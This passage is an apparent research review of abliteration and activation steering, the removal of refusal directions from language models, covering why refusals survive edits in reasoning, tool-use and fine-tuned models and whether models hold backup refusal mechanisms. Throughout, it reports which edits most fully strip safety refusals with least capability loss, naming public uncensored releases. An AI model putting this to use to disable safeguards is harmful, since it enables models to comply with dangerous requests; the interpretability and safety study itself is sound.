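*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also tests abliteration with two estimates of each model's refusal direction, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the reasoning. In both cases the researchers removed the direction from every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The results therefore compare the two estimates, but they do not compare removal at the prompt with removal in the reasoning.

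The table shows refusals on 487 test prompts. A prompt counts as refused if its mean score over repeated attempts is below 0.4. The last two columns give the mean score on 24 harder prompts that all four original models refused.

| Model | Refused before (%) | After, reasoning direction (%) | After, prompt direction (%) | Hard prompts, reasoning direction | Hard prompts, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
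| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The edits look very effective on the full test, but the threshold for counting a refusal is lenient. A model that refuses a prompt on one attempt in three and answers it fully on the others has a mean score of about 0.67, which does not count as a refusal. The researchers also used some of the test prompts to choose the layer for each direction, which probably lowered the refusal rates a little.

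The hard prompts show much more leftover refusal. A mean of 0.50 for Qwen3-8B could come from half-hearted answers or from a mixture of refusals and full answers. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.476, and the largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1 with this mean is

√(0.498 × 0.502) ≈ 0.500.

A value this close to the maximum is possible only if most scores are near 0 or 1. The edited Qwen3-8B therefore refused in about half of its attempts and complied almost fully in the other half.

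The models edited with the reasoning direction also typically scored 5 to 30% lower, in relative terms, than the originals on difficult tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

### How reasoning can bring a refusal back

Each word of a language model's reasoning becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence in the reasoning that mentions a law or a victim can therefore change what follows, just as a sentence in the prompt can, and editing the weights doesn't delete the meaning of that sentence.

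Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the written reasoning from that of the activations. They used the DeepSeek Llama model and 100 harmful prompts, all of which it normally refused. They subtracted a refusal direction from the activations while the model ran and did not edit the weights, so this is strictly steering, not abliteration. They then swapped the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of prompts the model complied with.

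| While the model writes its answer | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 48 |
| Steering | 39 | 94 |

Replacing the reasoning text without steering raised compliance by 48 points, and steering the activations with the original text raised it by 39. The two effects are about equally strong, and together they raised compliance by 94 points, close to the 87 expected if they simply added up. Steering left 61% of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, but only 6% when the model could write its reasoning again.

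The steering figures are the best results across layers. On 50 answers labelled by hand, the judge recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other answers, while a keyword count recognised only 36% of the refusals. The judge's errors could hide a difference of a few points, but not the gap between 39% and 94%.

When Yang and colleagues left out the reasoning, steering produced 70% compliance. They conclude that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal signal. This goes a little too far, because they do not report how often the model complies without reasoning or steering. It may simply refuse less when it doesn't reason. In the poorly aligned models of *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, however, cutting the reasoning short made refusals more common. Reasoning can therefore make a model more or less likely to refuse, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* finds both effects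 in GPT-OSS-20B.

In one example, the unedited DeepSeek model returns to refusal during its reasoning. It first writes that the request is illegal, then starts listing general approaches, supposedly out of curiosity. After several paragraphs it stops, repeats that all this is wrong and turns to lawful alternatives. The final answer is a plain refusal, although the middle of the reasoning, read alone, suggests that the model would comply.

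A small remaining tendency to turn back can add up over a long passage. Suppose that at each sentence an edited model has a 1% chance of turning to refusal for good. The chance that it gets through 50 sentences without doing so is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so 39% of such passages would end in refusal, although a test without reasoning might find almost none. This picture suits GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome forms gradually, better than the DeepSeek Llama model, where the first sentence often decides it.

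Objections can also persist in an edited model's reasoning without leading to a refusal. In an example from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the edited Qwen3-8B's reasoning mentions the law and the lack of consent several times and includes the option of declining, but ends with a decision to answer with warnings. The edit evidently left the model's recognition of harm largely intact, which fits evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

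### Warnings, changes of course and answers that stop short

The same kinds of reversal occur within the answer. There is less evidence of this for edited models, because most judges give the whole answer one label and do not record where a reversal happens.

Warnings are the most common case and the least like a refusal. Two edited DeepSeek models each began an answer with a paragraph on why it would be more responsible not to help, and then helped. The judge scored both answers above 0.9 because it was instructed to ignore disclaimers. A judge that read only the first hundred words would have recorded two refusals. Late warnings cause the reverse problem, as in Young's keyword counts on long answers.

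An answer that changes course partway is closer to a real refusal. One answer that Yang and colleagues steered with a direction estimated at the end of the reasoning starts by summarising general approaches to a harmful task, then says that the task is illegal and recommends studying how to defend against it. They list it as an example of compliance, but under the definitions used earlier in this report it is a half-answer at most. Some of the 43% compliance they measured in that condition may therefore come from answers that changed course in this way.

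Weakening refusal can also replace some outright refusals with deflections. When Khindkar and Povarova suppressed harm-related features in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, outright refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of answers were deflections, and only 10% were neither. The test used at most 20 prompts, so the last two figures represent two or three answers each.

An answer that stops short is hardest to classify. The model may have declined to go on, the test may have cut it off, or the edit may have damaged it. GPT-OSS-20B shows how much this can matter. After removal of the prompt direction, 39.9% of its attempts on the hard prompts never finished, often because the reasoning ran in a loop or turned to gibberish. The researchers scored these as 0, the same as a refusal, to avoid overstating the effect of the edit. The mean score of 0.56 in the earlier table includes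 them. Among the attempts that did finish, the mean was about

0.562 / (1 − 0.399) ≈ 0.94,

so hardly any of this model's apparent resistance was refusal. With the reasoning direction, only 4.1% of attempts failed to finish, and the same correction raises the mean just from 0.52 to 0.54. The two edits have almost the same score in the table, but one left a damaged model that rarely refused and the other a mostly working model that often did.

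### A second chance, or an edit that missed later tokens

Refusals may return late because the text the model has already written gives it another chance to recognise harm, or because the edit did not extend to the later tokens.

Standard abliteration applies at every token position, so it leaves no tokens literally unreached. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, both the intervention and the equivalent weight edit cover all layers and token positions. An incomplete edit lets part of the refusal direction through at early tokens as well as late ones.

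A looser version of this explanation, that a direction estimated at the end of the prompt may be wrong for the reasoning tokens, is more plausible. In each of the four reasoning models, the prompt direction and the reasoning direction generally had low cosine similarity. In the DeepSeek Llama model, removing the prompt direction left far more refusal on the hard prompts than removing the reasoning direction did. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction left slightly less refusal on those prompts. On the full test, removing the reasoning direction left less refusal in all four models, but the difference in those three was at most 3.5 points. A poor fit at later tokens therefore explains the DeepSeek Llama results well but explains very little in the other models.

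Even in the DeepSeek Llama model, this is only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues reached 94% compliance on that model by subtracting a direction taken from the end of the prompt, while projecting out a similar direction in the other study gave a mean score of only 0.29. The studies used different prompts, judges and contrasts, and subtracting a direction can push activations further than projecting it out. Still, a direction found at the prompt could remove refusals that the projection left.

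The influence of the text has stronger support, since swapping only the reasoning changed the outcome for about half of the prompts. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds support from a different behaviour. It used irrelevant steering directions to push five models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, often interrupted itself partway through an answer, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still on. A control experiment in which the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer suggested that when the model corrects itself depends largely on the text. The four smaller models rarely recovered this way. If the same holds for refusal, larger edited models may return to refusing more often than the 7 to 20 billion parameter models in the reasoning studies, but nobody seems to have tested this.

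A single weakened refusal signal can cause a late refusal when harmful detail pushes it back over its threshold, as in the toy model. Redundant refusal mechanisms would also produce late refusals. The reasoning studies did not examine the internals of an edited model at the point where it returned to refusing, which might have distinguished between these explanations.

### Tool use

An edit based on ordinary chat could also leave some refusals in place in tool-using tasks, where a model acts by issuing structured commands, called tool calls, to do things like send an email or search a database. Refusing in these tasks means not making the harmful call.

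Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, tested two Llama 3.1 models before and after abliteration on 28 harmful multi-step tasks that required tools such as email and a web browser. Before abliteration, both models refused all 28 when asked for advice in chat, but when given tools, the 70-billion-parameter model refused only 7 and the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 3. After abliteration, neither model refused any task, and each completed 26.

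The edit used a method designed for chat and still worked on these tasks. This is limited evidence against a separate refusal mechanism for tool use in these models, because there were so few refusals to remove. Finding no refusals in 28 tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 10% at the usual 95% level. The researchers also checked only the final outputs, and they note that a model could have refused at an earlier step. The system prompt told the models that no rules bound them, which may have lowered refusal rates both before and after the edit.

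Unedited models generally refuse less when they have tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests, with instructions either to reply in prose or to act through tools. The refusal rate was lower with tools in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 94% to 10%. The models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but with tools a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused.

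They also removed a refusal direction in increasing amounts and compared requests that a model had originally refused both in chat and in tool tasks. In every model where they could measure both, it took less removal to stop refusals in tool tasks than in chat. They avoided amounts that ruined performance on harmless tasks, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. They call the result suggestive because the direction may have suited one setting better than the other. The result implies that a partial edit would leave more refusal in chat than in tool tasks, which is the opposite of refusal returning when the model starts to act.

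Another test gave less consistent results. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) removed a refusal direction from five models and recorded the tool calls the models made on 200 harmful prompts. They used fixed rules, not a refusal judge, to decide whether a call was unsafe. The table shows percentages of prompts for three of the models before and after the removal. The chat figures come from a separate set of 240 prompts.

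| Model | Refused in chat | Made any tool call | Made an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68 → 33 | 13.5 → 23.0 | 12.0 → 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 → 33 | 42.5 → 47.0 | 32.5 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78 → 94 | 59.0 → 37.0 | 46.0 → 23.5 |

In Command R, chat refusals fell by 35 points but unsafe tool calls rose by only 6. Refusal may have survived in the tool setting, but the model may also have often failed to use the tools for reasons unrelated to safety. The original Command R called a tool on just 40% of harmless requests.

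Qwen3-14B became more cautious in both settings, and removing an adjusted version of the direction raised Gemma-3-27B's chat refusals from 66% to 100%. These increases probably reflect poor estimates of the direction rather than resistance in the models. Only Command R's direction passed the usual check that removing it barely changes answers to harmless prompts. Removing the unadjusted direction from Gemma made its output degenerate, so it issued no unsafe calls.

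Gupta and colleagues scored single tool calls without executing them, so their test can't show whether a model would have stopped after seeing the results of its first action.

### Conversations over several turns

There seems to be no published measurement of how often an edited model starts to refuse during an ordinary conversation after it has been helpful. The studies of reasoning suggest that earlier turns could make refusal either more or less likely. Earlier answers stay in the model's input, and the exchange experiment by Yang and colleagues indicates that compliant text makes further compliance more likely. But harmful detail also accumulates over a conversation, which could bring a refusal back. A useful test would give the original and edited models the same requests, separately and in a single conversation, and record the turn at which each refusal appears.

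## Repeated edits and repair fine-tuning

When an abliterated model still refuses some requests, its maker can edit it again or replace the first edit with a better one. Makers also train edited models further, usually to restore lost ability, and practitioners call this training "healing". Checking whether these steps end the remaining refusals or bring back old ones gives evidence about why refusals remain.

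Some edits leave almost no refusal behavior for another round to remove, as in the Alice test that Orr (2026) describes in *One Pass to Break Them All*, but many public releases leave more of it.

### An early repair

Maxime Labonne's Hugging Face article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024) describes how he abliterated Daredevil-8B, a merge of several 8-billion-parameter models. The edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark he ran. He then trained it on preference pairs by direct preference optimisation, which recovered most of the loss but did not improve the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Labonne suggested that the training data may have contained too little mathematics.

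If that is right, this kind of training mainly restores the behaviors its examples exercise, and its effect on refusal would depend on whether the examples include refusals. Labonne called the final model fully uncensored but gave no refusal rate from before or after the repair.

### Two edits of one Qwen model

HuiHui AI publishes many abliterated models, including a version of Qwen3.5-27B with more than 200,000 downloads. A small 2026 comparison tested the original model, HuiHui AI's version and a new, more careful edit of the original on 39 harmful prompts. The original refused 35 (90%), HuiHui AI's version refused 7 (18%) and the more careful edit refused none.

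HuiHui AI calls its own edit crude. That edit used one direction chosen by rule of thumb, while the careful edit used the best of many directions tested.

Thirty-nine prompts are few, but the two edited models disagreed on seven of them, and all seven disagreements went the same way. If each edit had been equally likely to be the one that left a refusal, the chance of this would be

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

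The careful edit probably leaves fewer refusals than the other version. The size of the difference is much less certain, since zero refusals in 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The comparison also counted refusals by keyword. The tester read a sample of the careful edit's answers and found them genuine, but some of the other version's seven "refusals" could be real answers with a warning attached.

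Either way, removing one well-chosen direction was enough to end the refusals, so the 18% in the popular version is weak evidence of a backup mechanism in Qwen3.5-27B.

HuiHui AI's version kept more refusals than the careful edit and did slightly more damage to the model's abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions whose popular answers are false, it lost 7.0 points, while the careful edit lost 6.2.

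### A release that still refuses 39% of harmful prompts

Sometimes a maker leaves refusals in place on purpose. The Hugging Face user hotdogs published *hotdogs/Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated*, a single-direction edit that still refuses 39 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 98 for the original model. The maker describes the 39% as a trade for fewer side effects, although the same page has a disclaimer warning that the model "will not refuse".

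The side effects were small. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83.9% to 83.4%. On 100 GSM8K problems, the model got 59 right instead of 62, a difference that could easily be chance. A stronger version of the edit had lowered the GSM8K score by about 14 points.

Before choosing a version to publish, the maker tested several strengths of the same edit on 20 harmful prompts and 40 multiple-choice questions. Removing the estimated direction exactly left 8 refusals out of 20. The published version reverses the direction slightly, which left 6. Stronger reversals left one refusal and then none, while multiple-choice scores stayed near or above the original model's 60%. The two strongest edits lowered the score to 22% and 17%, about chance or worse.

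This is better evidence about redundancy than it may seem, because all the edits changed the model along the same direction. In the toy model from the opening section, removing the first coordinate left the prompt at (3, 4) with a signal of 2.4, above the refusal threshold of 2. Reversing a fifth of that coordinate gives (−0.6, 4), and the signal becomes

0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.92,

so the model complies. An edit along a badly estimated direction can end all the refusals if it goes far enough, as long as everything feeds into one signal. With two separate detectors it can't, because the second detector reads only the second coordinate, which is still 4 however far the edit pushes the first.

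The results for Qwen3.8-27B look more like what a single signal would produce. But 20 prompts are too few to rule out a few persistent refusals, and 40 questions are too few to detect moderate damage. A strong push along one direction might also accidentally disrupt a second mechanism.

This model can keep its abilities with a refusal rate well below 39%. One of the public releases that Young scored was made from the same original model, and it refused only 1.4% of his prompts with almost no loss on benchmarks. The trade-off hotdogs faced between removing refusals and keeping abilities was specific to one estimated direction.

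An earlier attempt on the same model with an automated tool had gone much worse, leaving 97 of 100 refusals. hotdogs attributes this to the many matrices that the tool did not edit, which would make it an incomplete edit in the sense used here. Young got far better results with the same tool on the same original model, but the two may have used different versions or settings.

### Side effects that the usual checks miss

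Makers of abliterated models commonly check for side effects by measuring KL divergence on harmless prompts, and by this measure the hotdogs model is almost identical to its original. But a model can change in important ways even when the KL divergence is low. In a follow-up test, a carefully edited version of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, with a KL divergence of only 0.034, answered 790 TruthfulQA questions in its own words. The share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%.

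The edit did not seem to have removed the relevant knowledge. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell true statements from false ones with 87.3% accuracy before the edit and 86.7% after it. However, the edited model was more likely to assert things. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that no composer is recorded, while the edited model named one.

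The same test showed a smaller rise in a Llama model, from 42.2% to 47.7%, and none in Gemma-2-9B. The damage therefore varies between models, and a maker who accepts leftover refusals to avoid it may be doing so when their model would not have been damaged.

### Removing one direction after another

A second edit of a public model usually differs from the first in several ways. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, came closer to a controlled test of repeated passes, using five open chat models. They compared the usual difference of averages with iterative nullspace projection, which other researchers first developed to remove gender bias from a model's representations. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier can tell the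 two groups apart.

Rocchetti and Ferrara found that removing the whole series of directions consistently left more refusal than removing a single direction. The opposite would be expected if several mechanisms each used their own direction. Reversing the series, so that activations on harmful prompts crossed over to the harmless side, was about as effective as removing the single direction.

Their explanation is that plain removal leaves the activations on harmful prompts between the two groups, where a model may still refuse. This resembles the hotdogs result, where exact removal left 40% of the refusals and a stronger reversal eliminated them.

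Later rounds also did more harm than good. Using only the leading directions, Rocchetti and Ferrara kept most of the effect on refusal, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed close to that of the original models. In an earlier project report, *Removing refusal in LLMs* (2026), Rocchetti observed that the first direction in the series closely matched the difference of averages and that later ones added more noise than signal.

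The earlier report also shows why a falling refusal count can mislead here. Reversing the series in a Gemma model produced repeated text, which contains no refusal phrases. In the Yi and Qwen models, simply removing the series led to noticeably fewer unsafe answers than removing the single direction, so some answers without refusal phrases were probably evasive or useless.

*Palette* measured the gain from each round separately. *Palette* (2026) is a method for relaxing a model's safety training on one subject for authorised users. Each round chooses a refusal direction again and adapts the model again. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy of this control over five subjects was 79.7% at the start, and 90.0%, 91.5%, 91.9% and 91.9% after one to four rounds. The first round therefore supplied

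(90.0 − 79.7) / (91.9 − 79.7) ≈ 84%

of the total gain. On illegal activity, accuracy peaked after two rounds and then slipped slightly. These figures measure how well the model followed the intended policy, so they can't be read as refusal rates, but the pattern of quickly diminishing returns is similar.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), however, report in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that removing several directions suppressed refusal better than removing one or using specialised jailbreaks. They found several typical points among the activations on harmful prompts and measured a direction to each from the average activation on harmless prompts. Their directions can therefore lie close together, whereas each new direction in Rocchetti and Ferrara's series has to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The advantage may arise simply because several overlapping estimates cover the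 true direction better than one does.

### What a successful second round shows

Suppose a maker removes the first coordinate from the toy model, finds that the model still refuses the prompt at (3, 4), and estimates a new direction from the edited model. The remaining difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies entirely in the second coordinate. Removing that coordinate too brings the signal to zero, and the refusals end. Ending the refusals took two rounds, even though the model had only one mechanism, because the first estimate was 37 degrees off.

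The two-detector version of the toy model would behave the same way. The first round would disable one detector and the second would disable the other. A maker who sees the second round work can't tell from this which of the two models they have.

Comparing both rounds with a single better-chosen direction is more informative. In the toy model with one signal, that direction would do as well as both rounds. Rocchetti and Ferrara's results suggest the same for the models they tested, since one direction did at least as well as the whole series.

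Suiche reports a related result for a DeepSeek model that can process images. He steered the model at run time with either a direction estimated from it or one estimated from an earlier version. The two directions were far from parallel, with a cosine of −0.32. The unmodified model complied with 1 of 32 requests, compared with 27 when steered with its own direction and 31 when steered with the earlier version's.

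If the two directions belonged to two mechanisms that could each produce refusal alone, suppressing either one would have left the other working. Suiche takes the result to mean that refusal occupies a subspace of several dimensions. This may be true, but if disturbing any part of that subspace stops refusal, the remaining parts do not act as a backup.

Repeated rounds of abliteration could still uncover redundancy that these comparisons miss. Rocchetti and Ferrara computed all the directions in their series from activations of the unedited model, so the series would not reveal a mechanism that becomes active only after an edit. A second abliteration might, because it starts from the edited model. The five models in Rocchetti's earlier report also had at most 8 billion parameters, and none was a recent release.

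In some models, a larger intervention leaves more refusal. When Suiche increased the strength of his steering on the largest GLM-5.3 model, compliance fell from 12 to 9 of 32 requests. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash complied more often as the strength rose, until its output turned to gibberish, with no sign of this in the earlier results. He concludes that one direction does not capture refusal in the larger model. However, he did not try a series of directions on it, so he may have estimated the direction badly.

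### Answers that do not end

Edited models also have trouble finishing their answers. A language model ends an answer by producing an end marker. If it never does, it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, often repeating itself or producing empty lists.

Suiche relays measurements by Rob E Lee, who publishes modified models on Hugging Face. Among answers that fulfilled a harmful request, 64% of the original model's ended cleanly, compared with only 19% to 43% for the edited models. The edited models ended their answers to harmless prompts normally. The original presumably fulfilled fewer of the harmful requests, and probably milder ones, so part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts.

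Lee's explanation is that safety training ties refusal to stopping. A refusal is short and ends cleanly, so an edit that removes refusal might also damage the model's ability to stop. Suiche tested this on a Qwen model with his run-time steering. He took finished texts from the original and steered models and measured how likely each model was to place an end marker where each text ended. For the original model's texts, the two models' median log probabilities were nearly the same, at −8.54 and −8.46. For the steered model's texts, both models gave lower values, between −10.5 and −10.9.

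The steered model could therefore still identify a good place to stop, but its answers rarely reached one. Of its 32 answers, 27 broke off abruptly, compared with 6 from the original model. Suiche describes the end marker as about 100 times less likely at the ends of the steered texts, which is correct only if he used base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, which language-model software usually reports, the factor is roughly 7 to 11.

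Leftover refusals are harder to count when answers are cut off. An edited GLM-5.3-Flash from another publisher complied with 28 of 32 requests when answers were limited to 400 tokens, but with only 19 when the limit was 2,000. Suiche interprets drops like this as safety training taking effect again partway through the answer. His own steered version of the model fell from 21 to 16 when he allowed longer answers and checked them by hand. Some of the lost answers could instead have turned into rambling, since a longer answer gives a model more room to ramble as well as to refuse. He does not give separate counts for refusals and rambling.

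Scores can also undercount refusals. A steered version of Tencent's Hy4 reached a 4,096-token limit on all 32 harmful requests, so its score excludes any refusal that would have come later.

### Whether repair training brings refusals back

Lee also trained a model on complete answers with proper endings, after which 91% of its fulfilled answers ended cleanly, compared with 64% for the original. But according to Suiche, refusals return when users ask this model for short answers. This doesn't establish that the training caused the refusals, because Suiche doesn't give the refusal rate on the same short-answer requests before the training.

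A refusal is often the shortest reply a model has learned to give to a harmful request, so asking for short answers may bring refusals back even when the tendency to refuse has been weakened. This doesn't happen in every model. Asking the steered Hy4 for short answers raised its compliance from 24 to 30 of 32 requests, and the answers did not get any shorter.

Repair training could in principle restore old refusals even if its examples contain no refusals. Standard abliteration does not change the later parts of the network that read from the refusal direction, and ordinary training can change the edited matrices again. Since harmless prompts can also use the direction, writing to it again may help the model with the harmless tasks in the repair data. The old refusal mechanism would then receive its signal again.

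The toy model shows how little would be enough. After the edit, the prompt at (3, 2) has a signal of 1.2 and the model complies. If repair training restores half of the first coordinate, the activation becomes (1.5, 2) and the signal is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4,

so the model refuses again. No example in the training data taught it to refuse, and it has no backup mechanism.

Refusals can also come from the fine-tuning data. Many instruction and preference datasets contain answers written by other chat models, which refuse some requests. Training on those refusals teaches an edited model to refuse similar requests, whether or not the original model refused them. These refusals are new, so they are not evidence of what the edit left behind. Labonne's article does not discuss whether his preference pairs contained refusals.

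To find out whether returning refusals come from the repair data or from the model itself, a maker could remove every refusal from the data and repeat the repair. Any refusals that still return must come from the model. Checking only whether activations on harmful prompts have regained their component along the old refusal direction would be less reliable. Newly taught refusals might use that direction too, since the parts of the network that respond to it are still there.

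The before-and-after comparison also has to test the model alone. *Beyond "I cannot fulfill this request"* (2026) raised the safety score of an abliterated Llama-3-8B from 4.57 to 8.64 by adding a loop in which a smaller model judges and revises prompts. The higher score belongs to the combined system, since the loop runs outside the edited model and does not restore its ability to refuse.

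## Whether models hold backup mechanisms for refusal

Redundancy in the strictest sense would be a mechanism that becomes active only after an edit. Rocchetti and Ferrara's series could not reveal a mechanism of this kind. Researchers also use "redundancy" for weaker claims, each of which needs a different experiment.

### Dimensions, pathways and backups

The weakest claim is that refusal has several dimensions, meaning more than one direction in the residual stream affects whether the model refuses. A stronger claim is that refusal has parallel pathways, each able to make the model refuse without the others. The most specific claim is that refusal has a backup, a pathway that contributes little in the intact model and becomes active only when the main pathway fails.

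The table shows how a model would respond under each claim to a prompt it originally refused, if a researcher removed part A of the model, part B or both.

| Claim | Without A | Without B | Without both | B's activity in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several dimensions of one signal | Refusal weakens | Refusal weakens | Refusal weakens further or ends | Present |
| Parallel pathways | Still refuses | Still refuses | Complies | Present |
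| Main pathway A, backup B | Still refuses | Still refuses | Complies | Absent or weak |

If an edited model still refuses, that fills in only one entry in this table, the result of removing A. Parallel pathways and a backup would both produce this result, and so would a single signal with several dimensions if the edit leaves the signal above the threshold. To show parallel pathways, a researcher has to remove A and B separately and then together. Showing a backup also requires recording B's activity before and after removing A.

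Removing parts one at a time can hide redundant parts. Mueller (2024) discusses this problem, called overdetermination, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Researchers usually test whether a part causes a behaviour by disabling it and checking whether the behaviour stops. If either of two parts alone is enough to produce the behaviour, it continues when only one is disabled, so neither part seems to matter. Yang and colleagues call the written reasoning and the activations parallel signals, but the two are not fully redundant in this sense, because changing either one alone ended many of the refusals.

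### Features that switch on when others are removed

The most direct evidence for a backup comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream and a reading, which is zero for most features on most tokens. Researchers can remove one feature and leave the rest by setting its reading to zero and converting the result back into an activation. They can then see what the model does without that feature.

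The tests covered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the method started with the features whose directions were closest to the model's refusal direction and searched for a set whose removal led to a harmful answer. It then discarded features that had little effect on the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as many refusals do.

Prakash and colleagues next checked whether the selected features were active on the prompts they had been selected for, and found that most were not. When the researchers removed the active features but left the inactive ones in place, many of the harmful answers disappeared.

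| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features, all prompts together | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, dormant | 1,656 | 77 |
| Harmful answers with all selected features removed | about 284 (33%) | about 603 (70%) |
| Harmful answers with only the active features removed | 103 | 372 |

Setting a feature's activation to zero has no effect if it is already zero, so the dormant features can have mattered only if they would have become active once the others were removed. Prakash and colleagues conclude that they switch on to compensate, as a backup would.

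The inference that the features became active is sound, but it is less certain that they then restored refusal. The judge counted harmful answers, so a vague or garbled answer would also have counted as a failure. On Llama, removing the active features alone was enough in 372 of about 603 cases, so a backup could have restored refusal in at most 38% of them. On Gemma, the upper limit was about 64%.

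As a control, the researchers removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This led to no harmful answers on Llama and five on Gemma, so the selected features were clearly involved in refusal. A closer control for the backup claim would have removed the selected active features together with random dormant ones.

A follow-up analysis makes the dormant features harder to interpret. It included only prompts on which removing the dormant features alone had an effect. Removing a feature that is zero on every token should have no effect, so some of these features may have been active on tokens that the first check did not cover.

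On Llama, 74% of these features became active at the formatting tokens around the user's message, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every prompt. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the opening marker contain no information about the user's request. Features that become active there are therefore responding to the removal of other features, not to harm in the request.

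They could still affect refusal, because the model uses the marker when it processes later tokens. Prakash and colleagues raised these features at the marker and asked Gemma harmless questions. Gemma first described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher settings it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama never refused outright, but stray uses of "no" appeared in its text.

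The search also found features that depend on others rather than backing them up. The researchers fitted a factorization machine, a statistical model that takes pairs of features into account, to find further features related to the first set. On Llama, removing only these additional features led to harmful answers on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off some of the active features in the first set and reduced the others by 81% on average. The additional features therefore seem to feed the first set.

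Abliteration might disable the dormant features even if they are a true backup. The search selected features for their closeness to the refusal direction, and a single-direction edit removes everything the model writes along that direction. The edit would weaken both the main features and the backup to the extent that they write along it. Prakash and colleagues removed features from unedited models while the models were running, so they did not test whether the same features produce the refusals that remain after abliteration. They also tested only two fairly small models, and note that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

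### The hydra effect

The idea that later parts of a network make up for a missing earlier part predates this work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named it after the monster that grows new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

The researchers disabled one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Attention layers move information between tokens. In their examples, a later attention layer then supported the model's leading answer more than it did in the intact model. Some late layers of another type, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, also reduced it less. The effect was strongest when they disabled a middle layer, where these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support.

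This compensation happens while the model runs. The later layer's weights stay the same, but its output changes because its input has changed. If the researchers restore the disabled layer, the compensation disappears. An abliterated model therefore can't regain refusals through use. If its later layers compensate for the edit, they do so from the first prompt. Only further training, which changes the weights, can bring back a refusal that the edited model would not have given to the same input.

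Compensation on this scale could leave many refusals in place. Suppose that the refusal threshold is 2, the signal is 5, and one layer contributes 4 of that. Removing this layer's contribution leaves a signal of 1. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the signal becomes

1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8,

and the model still refuses.

Standard abliteration leaves less room for self-repair than the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, which disabled one layer and left every later layer intact. Abliteration normally stops all layers from writing along the refusal direction, so later layers could compensate only in other directions or through matrices that the edit missed. The experiment also tested facts about baseball, which may be a poor guide to refusal. Young raises the possibility that self-repair helps refusals survive an edit. If it does, a newer model with more self-repair could look as if it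 stored refusal in more dimensions.

### A switch or a counterweight

Self-repair may not involve a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of this core signal instead of only deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed.

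They then measured how much each of 81 other components supported the correct verdict. For most of them, the contribution lay close to a straight line,

contribution = a + γλ,

where a and γ are fixed numbers for that component. In 68 components γ was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative, so the component worked against the core signal.

Such a component can look like a backup. If a = 1 and γ = −2, for example, it contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the intact model, which opposes the verdict. When the core signal is removed, it contributes +1, which supports the verdict. A researcher who compared only these two cases would see a component that starts helping when the main one fails, even though it was active all along and its response to the core signal never changed.

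With a real switch, the components' contributions would stay flat until the core signal became weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two strengths in between. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They could also partly predict from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly.

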